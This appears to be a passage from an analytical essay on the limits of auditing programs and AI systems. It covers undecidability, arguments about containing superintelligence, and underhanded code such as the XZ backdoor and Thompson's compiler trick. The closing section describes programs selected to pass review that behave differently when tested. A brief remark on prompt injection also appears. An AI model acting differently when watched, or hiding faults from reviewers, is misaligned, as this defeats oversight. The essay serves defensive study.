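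These results make it hard to give a single figure for how much people can find by reading. The professionals who did well had a specification to compare the code with and a procedure that made them account for every statement. The reviewers who overlooked the negative number read about as many lines as the shortest program in Basili and Selby's experiment contained, but nobody had told them what the cost calculation must never do.

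### Language models as readers

Language models can also be tested on predicting what a program will do. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes training the model of that name on records of running programs. The records cover more than 120 million Python functions and include the values of the local variables after each line, which the model learned to predict from the source text. On CruxEval, a test of predicting the output of short Python functions, the model answered 94.3% of the questions correctly.

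Each CruxEval question is about a single run of a program. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on questions about all possible runs. They used 2,328 tasks from an international competition for software verification tools. Each task is to decide whether a C program will eventually stop for every possible input, and about two thirds of the programs do. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but tools and models can still do well on a particular collection of programs.

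In the competition, an entry earns 2 points for correctly answering that a program always stops and loses 32 for giving that answer when the program doesn't. Answering "unknown" loses no points. To reduce mistakes, the researchers sampled ten answers from a model for each task and counted a verdict only if all the definite answers agreed.

Under these rules OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, the tool that had won the competition. Meta's CWM scored 3,129, just below the tool in second place. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, scored 546. These comparisons are approximate because the researchers ran the models outside the official competition and with different computing resources.

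The models did much worse when they had to support their answers. If a model answered that a program might run forever, it also had to provide a "witness", a graph of program states containing a loop that the program could repeat without end. In one example, a variable starts between −5 and 5, and the program loops forever once the variable reaches 0. A separate tool then checked whether the program could behave as the graph showed. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "runs forever" answers and 40.7% of Claude's came with a valid witness. Most of the rejected graphs had the right format but showed something the program could not do.

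One possible explanation is that the graph format is awkward, so Sultan and colleagues also let models answer more simply, by stating exactly which inputs make the program run forever, for example "when x is negative and y is zero". On 40 short programs, Claude's first answer was right 87% of the time in this form and 80% as a graph. The format therefore made some difference, but Claude could usually produce a valid graph when the program was short. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products or squares, it gave the right condition 77% of the time. Its wrong answers on these programs often covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

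Every model tested scored lower as programs got longer. Longer programs may also be harder in other ways, so length itself may not be the cause. GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once, where the order of the threads' steps can change from run to run. It made almost no errors on simpler programs with loops, arrays or recursion.

The models did not seem to depend on helpful names. When Sultan and colleagues replaced function and variable names with meaningless ones, performance stayed the same. This is also some evidence that the models were not just recalling the programs from their training data. The test doesn't show how they would perform with names that suggest the wrong behavior, since meaningless names don't mislead a reader.

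OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models with considerably stronger ones, so these numbers probably understate what current models can do. The models also had to work from the text alone, and Sultan and colleagues recommend pairing them with tools that check their reasoning. The gap between verdicts and witnesses is still useful because it resembles what happened when programmers thought aloud. Both people and models can give the right answer without a valid reason for it. An auditor who receives only the answer cannot tell whether the reasoning was valid, but can check a witness.

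### Longer programs and more time

Most of this evidence comes from short pieces of code. The snippets of C had about four lines, the Java methods that Scalabrino and colleagues used had about 38, and the programs that Basili and Selby's professionals read had a few hundred at most. Many of the readers were students, including 50 of the 63 developers in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, according to De Silva and colleagues. Readers usually had minutes or hours to study code they had never seen. An auditor of an important system may have weeks, and can look up how a library behaves, run parts of the program and ask the people who wrote it.

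More time and skill should remove some of the errors described above. An expert in C knows what a leading zero means, and a reader with the documentation can find out what `getCookie(url)` does when there is no cookie. Time and skill may not help with the negative number of vacation days, which took no special knowledge to understand. Longer programs also require the reader to think of more questions, and they have more places where one part may depend on another.

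Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 open-source projects in which Thompson and Wagner concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. We can't tell from either result how many flaws the reviewers missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project.

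Some of the best evidence on longer programs comes from the same NASA laboratory. According to Basili, the lab tried an approach called Cleanroom, in which developers may not run their own code and must rely on reading it until a separate team tests it. On the first project, a system of about 40,000 lines, developers spent about half of their coding time reading, compared with the usual 10%, and two of them read all the code. Failures during testing fell by 25% and productivity rose by about 30%. A later project of 160,000 lines seemed less successful on both measures, though its developers also worked off site with less support. The next large project went very well.

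Even in the first project, only 26% of the faults were found by both readers. A rough estimate of how many faults neither found assumes that the 26% is a share of the faults found by at least one reader, that the readers were equally good and worked independently, and that every fault was equally easy to find. If each reader finds a fraction *p* of all the faults, the share of the found faults that both find is *p*/(2 − *p*), which equals 26% when *p* is about 41%. Together the two readers would then have missed about a third of all the faults. The true share missed by both was probably higher, because some faults are harder to see than others and both readers are likely to miss the same hard ones.

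## What undecidability proves and what it leaves open

Two careful readers can together miss a third of the faults in a program, so it would help to have a checker, a program that analyzes other programs without error. But no checker can correctly answer questions about behavior for every program. Turing's proof for one such question, whether a program ever stops, takes only a few steps and helps show what the result leaves open.

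### A program that does the opposite

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. Suppose someone offers a Python function, `halts(text, data)`, that always finishes and always gives the right answer. The text of a program is itself data, so a program can take a program's text as input, even its own. Anyone could then write this:

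```python
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True:
            pass
    return "stopped"
```

The function `contrary` takes a program's text, calls `halts` to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is given its own text and `halts` returns True, meaning that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns False, `contrary` stops at once. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so no function can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

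The proof applies however `halts` works, so neither a faster computer nor a more intelligent AI system can get around it. For any proposed method, the proof constructs a specific program that the method gets wrong. That program is artificial because it contains the method itself. But programs that nobody designed to be difficult can also be hard to settle. The Collatz function contains no such method, and nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number.

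A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. The halting problem was one of the first examples.

### From halting to every question about output

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability result from halting to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. This result, now called Rice's theorem, covers almost everything an auditor might want to know about a program's output.

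A property is semantic in Rice's sense if it depends only on the result the program gives for each input, counting "never stops" as a result. "Never returns a water level above 90" is semantic, and so is "gives two loan applicants the same answer if their files differ only in sex". "Has fewer than 100 lines" and "contains no loops" are properties of the text, and a simple tool can check them. "Stops within 1,000 steps when the input is 5" is not semantic either, because a fast program and a slow one can give the same results. Anyone can check it by running the program for 1,000 steps.

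A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not. A checker for a trivial property can give the same answer for every program. It could always answer yes for "either stops or runs forever on a given input", which is true of every program, and always answer no for "solves the halting problem", which is true of none.

Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose someone has a checker for "sorts every list correctly". Take any program M and input w, and write a new program:

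```python
def combined(x):
    run(M, w)
    return example(x)
```

The first line of the body runs M on w and ignores the result. Let `example` be a program that sorts correctly. If M stops on w, `combined` then sorts x, so it has the property. If M never stops on w, `combined` never returns, so it lacks the property. Applying the checker to the text of `combined` would therefore show whether M stops on w, without running anything. Since M and w could be any program and input, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same proof works for any other property that a never-stopping program lacks, if `example` is a program that has it.

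Safety requirements usually need a slightly different proof, because a program that does nothing also does nothing forbidden. The never-stopping program, for instance, never returns a level above 90, so it has this property. In that case, let `example` be a program without the property, such as one that always returns 91. If M stops on w, `combined` returns 91 and breaks the rule. If M never stops, `combined` never returns a level and obeys the rule. A "no" from the checker therefore means that M stops on w, and a "yes" means that it runs forever.

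### One program at a time

Rice's theorem rules out a method that always finishes, is always right and works for all programs. But an auditor usually has one program to judge, and may be able to settle what it does without such a method. For example, a function whose only line is `return 5` never returns 91.

Mathematicians have done this for a very large collection of programs. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It has a fixed number of states, and a table tells it what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take before stopping, starting from a blank tape. No algorithm can solve this for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each one for that many steps,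 since any machine still running after that would never stop.

For n = 5, however, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the answer is 47,176,870. There are more than 16 trillion tables with five states, but many are copies of each other with the names changed, or differ only in entries that the machine never uses. That left 181,385,789 machines to settle. The team wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognizes certain kinds of behavior and returns "unknown" for everything else. They ran the deciders in sequence, passing each unsettled machine to the next. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of these starts to repeat itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

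The proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof, verified the result. The proof is more than 27,000 lines long, but a person who trusts Coq only has to read the 121 lines that state the theorem and its definitions. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the case of four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove this value.

The project also shows that even small programs can be difficult to settle. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, follows a rule much like Collatz's. It starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops if the odd numbers in the sequence ever become more than twice as numerous as the even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like coin tosses, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10 to the power 224 million, but nobody has proved that it won't happen. According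 to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines remained undecided on October 30, 2026, although AI systems had helped to settle many of the others.

Some questions about programs can't be answered with ordinary mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove from those axioms that the machine runs forever, unless the axioms are contradictory and so prove everything. So although undecidability doesn't make any particular program impossible to judge, an auditor isn't guaranteed to be able to judge it.

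### Checkers that answer "unknown"

Rice's theorem also permits a checker that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". An auditor could approve only the programs that the checker proves safe. Every such checker will fail to prove some safe programs safe, and its usefulness depends on how many. A programmer whose safe program fails the check can often rewrite it so that it passes. Rice's theorem has no bearing on how often this works, because it covers all possible programs, and programmers can choose which ones to write.

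The theorem also allows a search that will eventually find an input that makes the program return a level above 90, if one exists. The searcher tests the program on more and more inputs and lets it run for longer on each. If there is no such input, the search will never end, and the searcher will never know whether the next test would find one.

### Languages in which every program stops

Another way around the theorem is to restrict the language. If the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before it starts, and functions may not call themselves, every program stops. Such programs compute what mathematicians call primitive recursive functions. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) points out that Rice's theorem is false for these functions. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program in general whether it returns 0 for the input 5, but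 in this restricted language one can find out by running the program.

Many other questions remain undecidable. For any program M and input w, a programmer can write a function in the restricted language that takes a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This function always finishes, and it returns 1 for some n exactly when M eventually stops on w. A checker that could decide whether any given function in the language ever returns 1 would therefore solve the halting problem. The 2016 paper shows that it is also undecidable whether a function in the language ever gives the same output for two different inputs, and whether it produces every whole number.

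Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, worked out exactly which questions are decidable in languages of this kind. Any decidable question can be answered by running the program on finitely many inputs and using one fact from its text, an upper limit on how complex the function it computes can be. A requirement about infinitely many inputs is therefore often undecidable, even when every run is certain to finish.

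Limiting a program's memory removes this problem, at least in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same steps forever. If it does receive inputs, an exhaustive search can find every state that those inputs could lead to. All real computers have finite memory, so these questions are decidable for any given machine.

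### When the list of cases is too long

A finite list of cases can still be far too long to check. Suppose a program with no loops takes 300 yes-or-no inputs, combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and returns True or False. One way to find out whether it ever returns True is to try all 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of inputs. A computer trying a billion billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

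In practice, programs called solvers often settle much larger formulas by exploiting patterns in them. Whether some method is fast for every formula is the P versus NP question. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" answer that quickly, given the right evidence. The 300-variable problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check a combination that makes the program return True. If P equals NP, there is also a fast general method for finding such a combination or establishing that none exists, and an auditor could use it to look for inputs that cause harm. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

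In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The conjecture concerns calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that experts had considered it a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP, the harder question, remains open. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains, a calculation covered by the new proofs has to give the right formula for all numbers. An ordinary program can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, so it has more opportunities for shortcuts.

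Another theorem, the time hierarchy theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, does exclude some shortcuts. A version of the `contrary` program shows how. Suppose a function called `soon` could determine whether a program will stop within 2^n steps on an input of n characters, and needed only about n³ steps. If `soon` replaces `halts` in `contrary` and the new function is given its own text, the new function loops forever when `soon` returns True and stops after about n³ steps when `soon` returns False. Since n³ is less than 2^n if the text is long enough, and a programmer can lengthen the text by adding comments, `soon` is wrong either way. No general method can predict the result of every long run in far fewer steps than the run itself might take.

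### Irreducible programs

The time hierarchy theorem still allows shortcuts for particular programs. For example, if a program adds 7 a trillion times, one multiplication gives the result. But the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes with very simple rules have no such shortcut. He calls these processes computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out their later states with much less effort than it takes to run them. If he is right, a person could have a short, readable set of rules and still have no better way to learn what they do than to run them.

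A critic of interpretability research, which tries to explain neural networks by studying their insides, used this idea in an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critic compares an advanced AI system in its environment to an ecosystem, whose future biologists often cannot calculate. The critic argues that the most efficient way to predict exactly what the system will do is to run it in that environment, and that knowing its internal details offers no shortcut. The critic expects only rough models to give reliable predictions, and expects those predictions to be limited in scope. In a forest, for example, it may be impossible to predict which tree will fill a particular gap but possible to predict the overall mix of species.

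If this argument works, it applies to readable world models as well as to neural networks. But it relies on an analogy with biology, and it concerns predictions of a system's exact course. Auditors usually ask narrower questions, and they can answer some of these from the program's text even when the process as a whole is irreducible. Suppose a program starts with a total of zero and adds either 2 or 4 at each step, and a long, irreducible calculation determines which. The exact total after a million steps may be impossible to know without running the program. But anyone who has read the line that does the adding knows that the total will be even and between 2 million and 4 million.

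In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that people can predict coarse features of some irreducible systems. They studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change color at each step according to their own color and their neighbors' colors. They grouped the cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and looked for a simpler rule that described how the blocks changed. They found such rules for many automata, including one that can carry out any computation and whose detailed behavior is therefore undecidable in general. But they could choose which information to discard. An auditor needs to predict a particular feature, such as whether the system causes harm, and that feature may not be predictable.

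### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Several researchers have used undecidability to argue that people cannot guarantee the safety of advanced AI. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The argument starts with a hypothetical function, `Harm(R, D)`, that decides whether running program R on input D will harm people. To show that this function cannot exist, the paper describes a program that runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and then calls `HarmHumans()`. The program causes harm only if T stops, so `Harm` would solve the halting problem. This is the same construction as `combined`.

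The theorem covers all programs, but a superintelligence would be a single program. To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any Turing machine, that its input would be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language would include at least one harmful command. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a system.

The assumption strengthens the argument, because if a single program will run any machine it receives and cause harm when that machine stops, no algorithm can decide for every input whether even that one program will cause harm. But a program can be capable of simulating every machine without causing harm when one stops. A Python interpreter on a computer with no network connection can run any program that fits in memory, and none of those programs can send an email. The people who build a system have some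 control over whether the result of a simulation can trigger a harmful action.

The conclusion also depends on what containment means. Alfonseca and colleagues require a controller that stops a program if it would cause harm and allows it otherwise. A controller that may also stop harmless programs can avoid the problem by allowing only those it can prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate solutions are possible and conclude that some error rate will always remain, but the errors could all be false alarms. In practice, a controller with too many false alarms is useless, and undecidability doesn't determine how many there have to be.

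Evidence about real systems is more informative here. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. They argue that any fixed policy against attacks that manipulate context either lets some through or blocks legitimate requests.

Alfonseca and colleagues also write that solving the harm problem requires simulating the program in isolation. But a proof can cover every run of a program without simulating any of them, as with the sorting network that always sorts. A controller could also let the program run and intervene only when it reaches `HarmHumans()`, without having to predict whether it will. Outside their proof, harmful actions are not labeled this way, so the controller would have to recognize them, which is difficult but is a separate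 problem from undecidability.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the suggestion that people could build a superintelligence in a restricted language. They reply that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change need programs without such limits, but they don't prove this. Coping with a complicated world may not require unlimited memory or unlimited time for each decision.

They also illustrated the difficulty of checking AI with the busy beaver problem, since about 40 machines with only five states were still unsettled when they wrote. Blanchard and colleagues have since settled all of them, so those machines were an open problem rather than a permanent barrier. The difficulty returns with just one more state.

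### Building systems that must stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can check every possible AI system, but argue that particular systems can still be proved safe. Developers could start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Infinitely many systems could be built this way, each with a proof.

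Suppose someone has written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, one could run it on all 2^L inputs and check each output with the judge. This would settle whether the network is aligned with the judge, but it is rarely practical, because even a message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible versions.

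Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The system shows each output to a judge before releasing it, and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one prepared in advance. Every released output is then acceptable to the judge, whatever the network does. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and writing a good judge is a large part of the original problem. A judge that sees one output at a time may also approve a series of actions that are harmful in combination.

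Agents create a further problem because they call a language model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose to make them stop, for example by ending the run after a fixed number of steps. They claim that once an AI system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable too, but this is not true in general. For example, a function that runs a program M for n steps and returns 1 if M has halted, and 0 otherwise, always stops. But no algorithm can decide for every M whether this function ever returns 1, because that would solve the halting problem. The claim does hold if inputs have a fixed length. It also holds if the same step limit applies to every run, because a program can read only a limited amount of input in a limited number of steps.

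Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the agent a goal that includes a growing penalty for time, so that the penalty eventually exceeds any possible reward. An agent that pursues this goal effectively would stop. But the penalty cannot guarantee that a trained system stops, because the system may not pursue the goal its developers specified. Whether it does is the question the paper set out to answer. A step counter outside the agent does not depend on the agent's goals.

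### Newer arguments from the same theorems

The obvious reply to arguments based on Turing machines is that real computers have finite memory. Melo and colleagues answer that checking one computer would require a much larger one, which would itself need a still larger one to check it. This is true if the checker has to list every possible state, because a computer with one million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 of them. But a short proof can cover a huge number of states, so checking a computer by proof does not always require a larger one.

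*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to the class of all finite hardware. The theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether a logical statement is true in every finite structure. But an auditor normally examines a system running on hardware of a known size. The number of cases to check is then finite, and the difficulty is that there are so many.

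The same paper argues that Rice's theorem applies to alignment because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. That is correct, but a property of the text can sometimes guarantee a property of the behavior. If a program contains no loops and no function calls, it stops. If a language has no command for opening a network connection, and the system that runs it adds none, no program in that language will open a connection. A checker that looks for such properties will reject many safe programs, but it can be right about every program it accepts.

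Other arguments go further than the theorems allow. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from the halting problem that computers cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. Computers can make such predictions in many cases, as the deciders did for nearly all of the five-state machines. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the results of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. Even if some questions about a system are undecidable, others may be easy, and the theorems don't establish whether the questions that matter for safety are among the undecidable ones.

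*The Alignment Trap* (2025) avoids the objection about finite memory by relying on complexity instead of undecidability. Some of its theorems concern how rare safe policies are among all possible policies. Rarity would be a serious problem if developers picked policies at random. But correct sorting programs are also extremely rare among all possible texts, and programmers write them every day because they know what they are aiming for.

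Programmers also usually write a program so that they and their colleagues can explain why it works. This makes ordinary programs much easier to judge than the arbitrary programs covered by Rice's theorem, but an auditor can rely on this only if the author wants the program to be understood.

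## Programs written to mislead their readers

Underhanded code looks clear and innocent but does something else by design. Obfuscated code is deliberately and openly hard to read, like the contest entries from which Gopstein and colleagues took their confusing patterns, and an auditor can reject it for that reason alone. Mistaken code is wrong by accident, and its author would usually be glad to correct it.

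A program's text may not show whether a fault is a mistake or a trick. Someone who wanted the tank to exceed its limit could type 84 instead of 80 as the drain's threshold and, if a reviewer noticed, claim it was a typo.

### A contest for innocent-looking code

Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write C code that looks as readable and trustworthy as possible but secretly does something malicious. The contest's announcement (2015) describes it as in many ways the opposite of the obfuscated-code contest. In earlier rounds, the task was to write programs that miscounted votes, shaved money off financial transactions or leaked information to an eavesdropper.

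Entries earned more points for being short and readable, and for faults that could pass as honest mistakes if someone found them. Hidden behavior scored higher if its author could trigger it easily but it would rarely occur by accident. Common methods also scored higher than strange ones, because a strange method might make a reviewer suspicious.

The 2015 round, run with the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, was about a disarmament treaty between two imaginary countries. Each has agreed to destroy warheads and wants to know that the other is destroying real ones. A radiation scan would show this, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. So the countries agree on an "information barrier", a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison that rejected scans that didn't match, except under unusual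 conditions that the country being inspected could arrange.

The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* gives the example of a country that has 1,000 nuclear warheads and has promised to destroy 950. The country could present 50 real warheads and 900 fakes, and keep the other 950 real ones.

More than 40 people entered the Underhanded C contest. The winner, Swedish programmer Åkesson, used 66 lines in three files, less than half the length of the vacation program that Braz and colleagues gave their reviewers. Craver calls the code completely innocent-looking, simple and short in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, and explains that it could lead an inspector to accept a fake warhead as real.

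The contest shows that such programs exist, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed. The judges chose the best of many attempts and knew that every entry hid something. Nobody tested how many unsuspecting reviewers would have missed the winner's trick. Real inspectors might have been less prepared than the judges. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, there were no standards at the time for writing or reviewing arms-control software, although inspectors had several ways to check hardware, such as choosing devices at random and taking them apart.

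### Why results on honest code do not carry over

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of defect, and reviewers always catch nine of them and never catch the tenth. They will catch 90% of accidental defects, but none of those planted by an adversary who knows their weakness and uses the tenth kind every time. The reviewers' success rate against accidents is an average over all kinds of defect, weighted by how common each one is. Their success rate against a well-informed adversary is their lowest rate for any kind that serves the adversary's purpose.

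Adding reviewers may not help if they all miss the same defects. If each reviewer missed a random 10% of defects, independently of the others, two reviewers would together miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. But a hundred reviewers who all miss the same 10% will together still miss 10%. Adding one reviewer who can see those defects would help more than adding any number who can't.

Cryptographic protocols, which computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions, may involve only two to five messages, yet people kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham blame an opponent who can alter messages at will. They compare designing a protocol to programming a computer whose answers are subtly wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*,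 contrasts this computer with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only from random faults.

Reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues missed the negative number of vacation days far more often than the SQL injection, so an attacker who had read the results would choose a flaw like the negative number.

An attacker has to know where the blind spot is to do better than picking among the ten kinds at random. Attackers can look for it by trying out drafts on their colleagues, or on the same AI models that an auditor uses for review. Auditors can make this less useful by combining reviewers and tools with different weaknesses, and by not announcing which ones they will use.

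### When the text is not the program that runs

Even a perfect reader can judge only the text in front of them. In languages such as C, a program called a compiler translates that text into an executable, a file of instructions that the processor runs. If the compiler adds something during translation, the executable will do things that are not in the text.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an extreme case, in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, changed a C compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source text would have noticed the change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognize its own source text and insert both changes whenever someone compiled a new copy. He could then delete both changes from the text. Every later compiler built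 with the altered one would still contain them, although neither the compiler's text nor the login program's showed any trace. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source text can protect people from untrusted code.

A simpler mismatch nearly gave an attacker access to a large number of servers in 2024. XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools that many Linux systems include. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements in 2021. Another account pressured the unpaid maintainer by complaining about slow progress. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could apparently approve changes alone. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in.

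Someone who read only the library's C code would not have found the backdoor. Its main part was in files that looked like test data, and a script that put it into the library was in the released archive but not in the public repository, where people normally read the code. According to *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), the attackers hid it this way because a direct change to the C code would have been obvious. The prospect of review therefore moved the attack to a place where fewer people looked.

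The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor because of how the program ran. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool was producing errors. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the liblzma library before most Linux distributions had adopted the new version.

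Language models may make this kind of discovery less dependent on luck. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared the compiled library with an earlier version and correctly labeled the changes malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, labeled them benign when it worked from its own summaries. This is a single case, and the incident may have been in GPT-5's training data.

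### Defences that do not depend on spotting the trick

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same text gets exactly the same executable. Anyone can then check that the file they downloaded came from the published text. This check would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built the library from the altered archive in the same way would have got the same backdoored library. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the difference. *Build Code is Still Code* proposes running each phase of a build in isolation, with access only to the files it should need, so that test files cannot end up in the compiled library.

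Reproducible builds also do not solve Thompson's problem if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler's *Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* presents a method that uses a second, unrelated compiler as a check. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built from its own source text:

1. The auditor compiles that text with the unrelated compiler. The new executable differs from the suspect one, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave as the text describes.
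2. The auditor uses the new executable to compile the same text again.
3. The auditor compares the result with the suspect executable. If the text describes the suspect compiler accurately, they should match bit for bit.

An addition like Thompson's would make the two executables differ, unless the unrelated compiler inserted the same addition. The attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers, and the auditor can choose the second one after the attack. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that it works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one. But a match shows only that the text and the executable correspond, so someone still has to read the text, which may itself be written to mislead.

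A restricted language can make a program easier to read by leaving out features that often surprise people. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser describe a prototype warhead detector they built for about $700, and suggest SPARK-Ada, a language for software that must be highly reliable, as one option for later versions. Their comparison method takes about five lines of code and reliably distinguished a radioactive test source from the same source with a weak second one beside it. However, the prototype ran those lines in Python on a version of Linux, so an inspector would have to trust Python and Linux too. The paper therefore also suggests moving most or all of the work to a simpler programmable chip.

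A second, independently written program can defeat a trick that no reader has found in the first. Each country could write its own comparison program, and inspectors could accept a warhead only if both programs output "yes", so a fake would have to pass both. This safeguard fails if the two programs share a faulty component or if both countries worked from the same faulty specification.

An older version of a program can help reveal a backdoor in a new one. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs the new version on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. It records what the program asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file. It raises an alarm if a request pattern is unusual for the new version and the old version does not produce it on the same input. On average, Lily detected 90% of backdoors in individual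 changes and 83% in full releases. It raised false alarms for 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

Those detection rates come from a public collection of backdoors whose authors were not trying to evade Lily, so an adversary who was trying might evade it more often. Kokkonis and colleagues examined several ways to do so and concluded that they would take considerable effort with no guarantee of success. The tool also looks for unexpected actions, so it would be less suitable for a warhead detector, where the harm comes from a wrong answer.

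### Can a world model mislead without an author?

When a language model writes a world model and revises it until it passes a set of tests, perhaps nobody wants to deceive the auditor. The program could still, in principle, be misleading if the procedure rewards passing review.

This problem arises when a search repeatedly builds on the programs reviewers approve, not when programs are reviewed only once. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate programs, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers reject 90 of the harmful ones. The remaining 10 all look harmless, but the share of harmful programs has fallen from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose the search uses the approved programs to generate new ones, and harmful programs score higher and so leave twice as many descendants as sound ones. After seven rounds, the 10 have become 1,280 and outnumber the 900 sound programs, even though the reviewers rejected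 every program with a fault they could see.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it depends on faulty programs scoring higher. They might if reviewers prefer tidy code. For example, the tank model without the drain rule fits the first twelve steps and is shorter than the correct model. A search that rewarded both accuracy on those steps and a reviewer's opinion of the code could select the wrong model, even though nobody had tried to hide the drain.

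The clearest evidence that selection can produce misleading behavior without an author comes from digital evolution, in which programs copy themselves with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how a researcher named Ofria tried to prevent mutations from speeding up copying. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, some programs survived because they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test.

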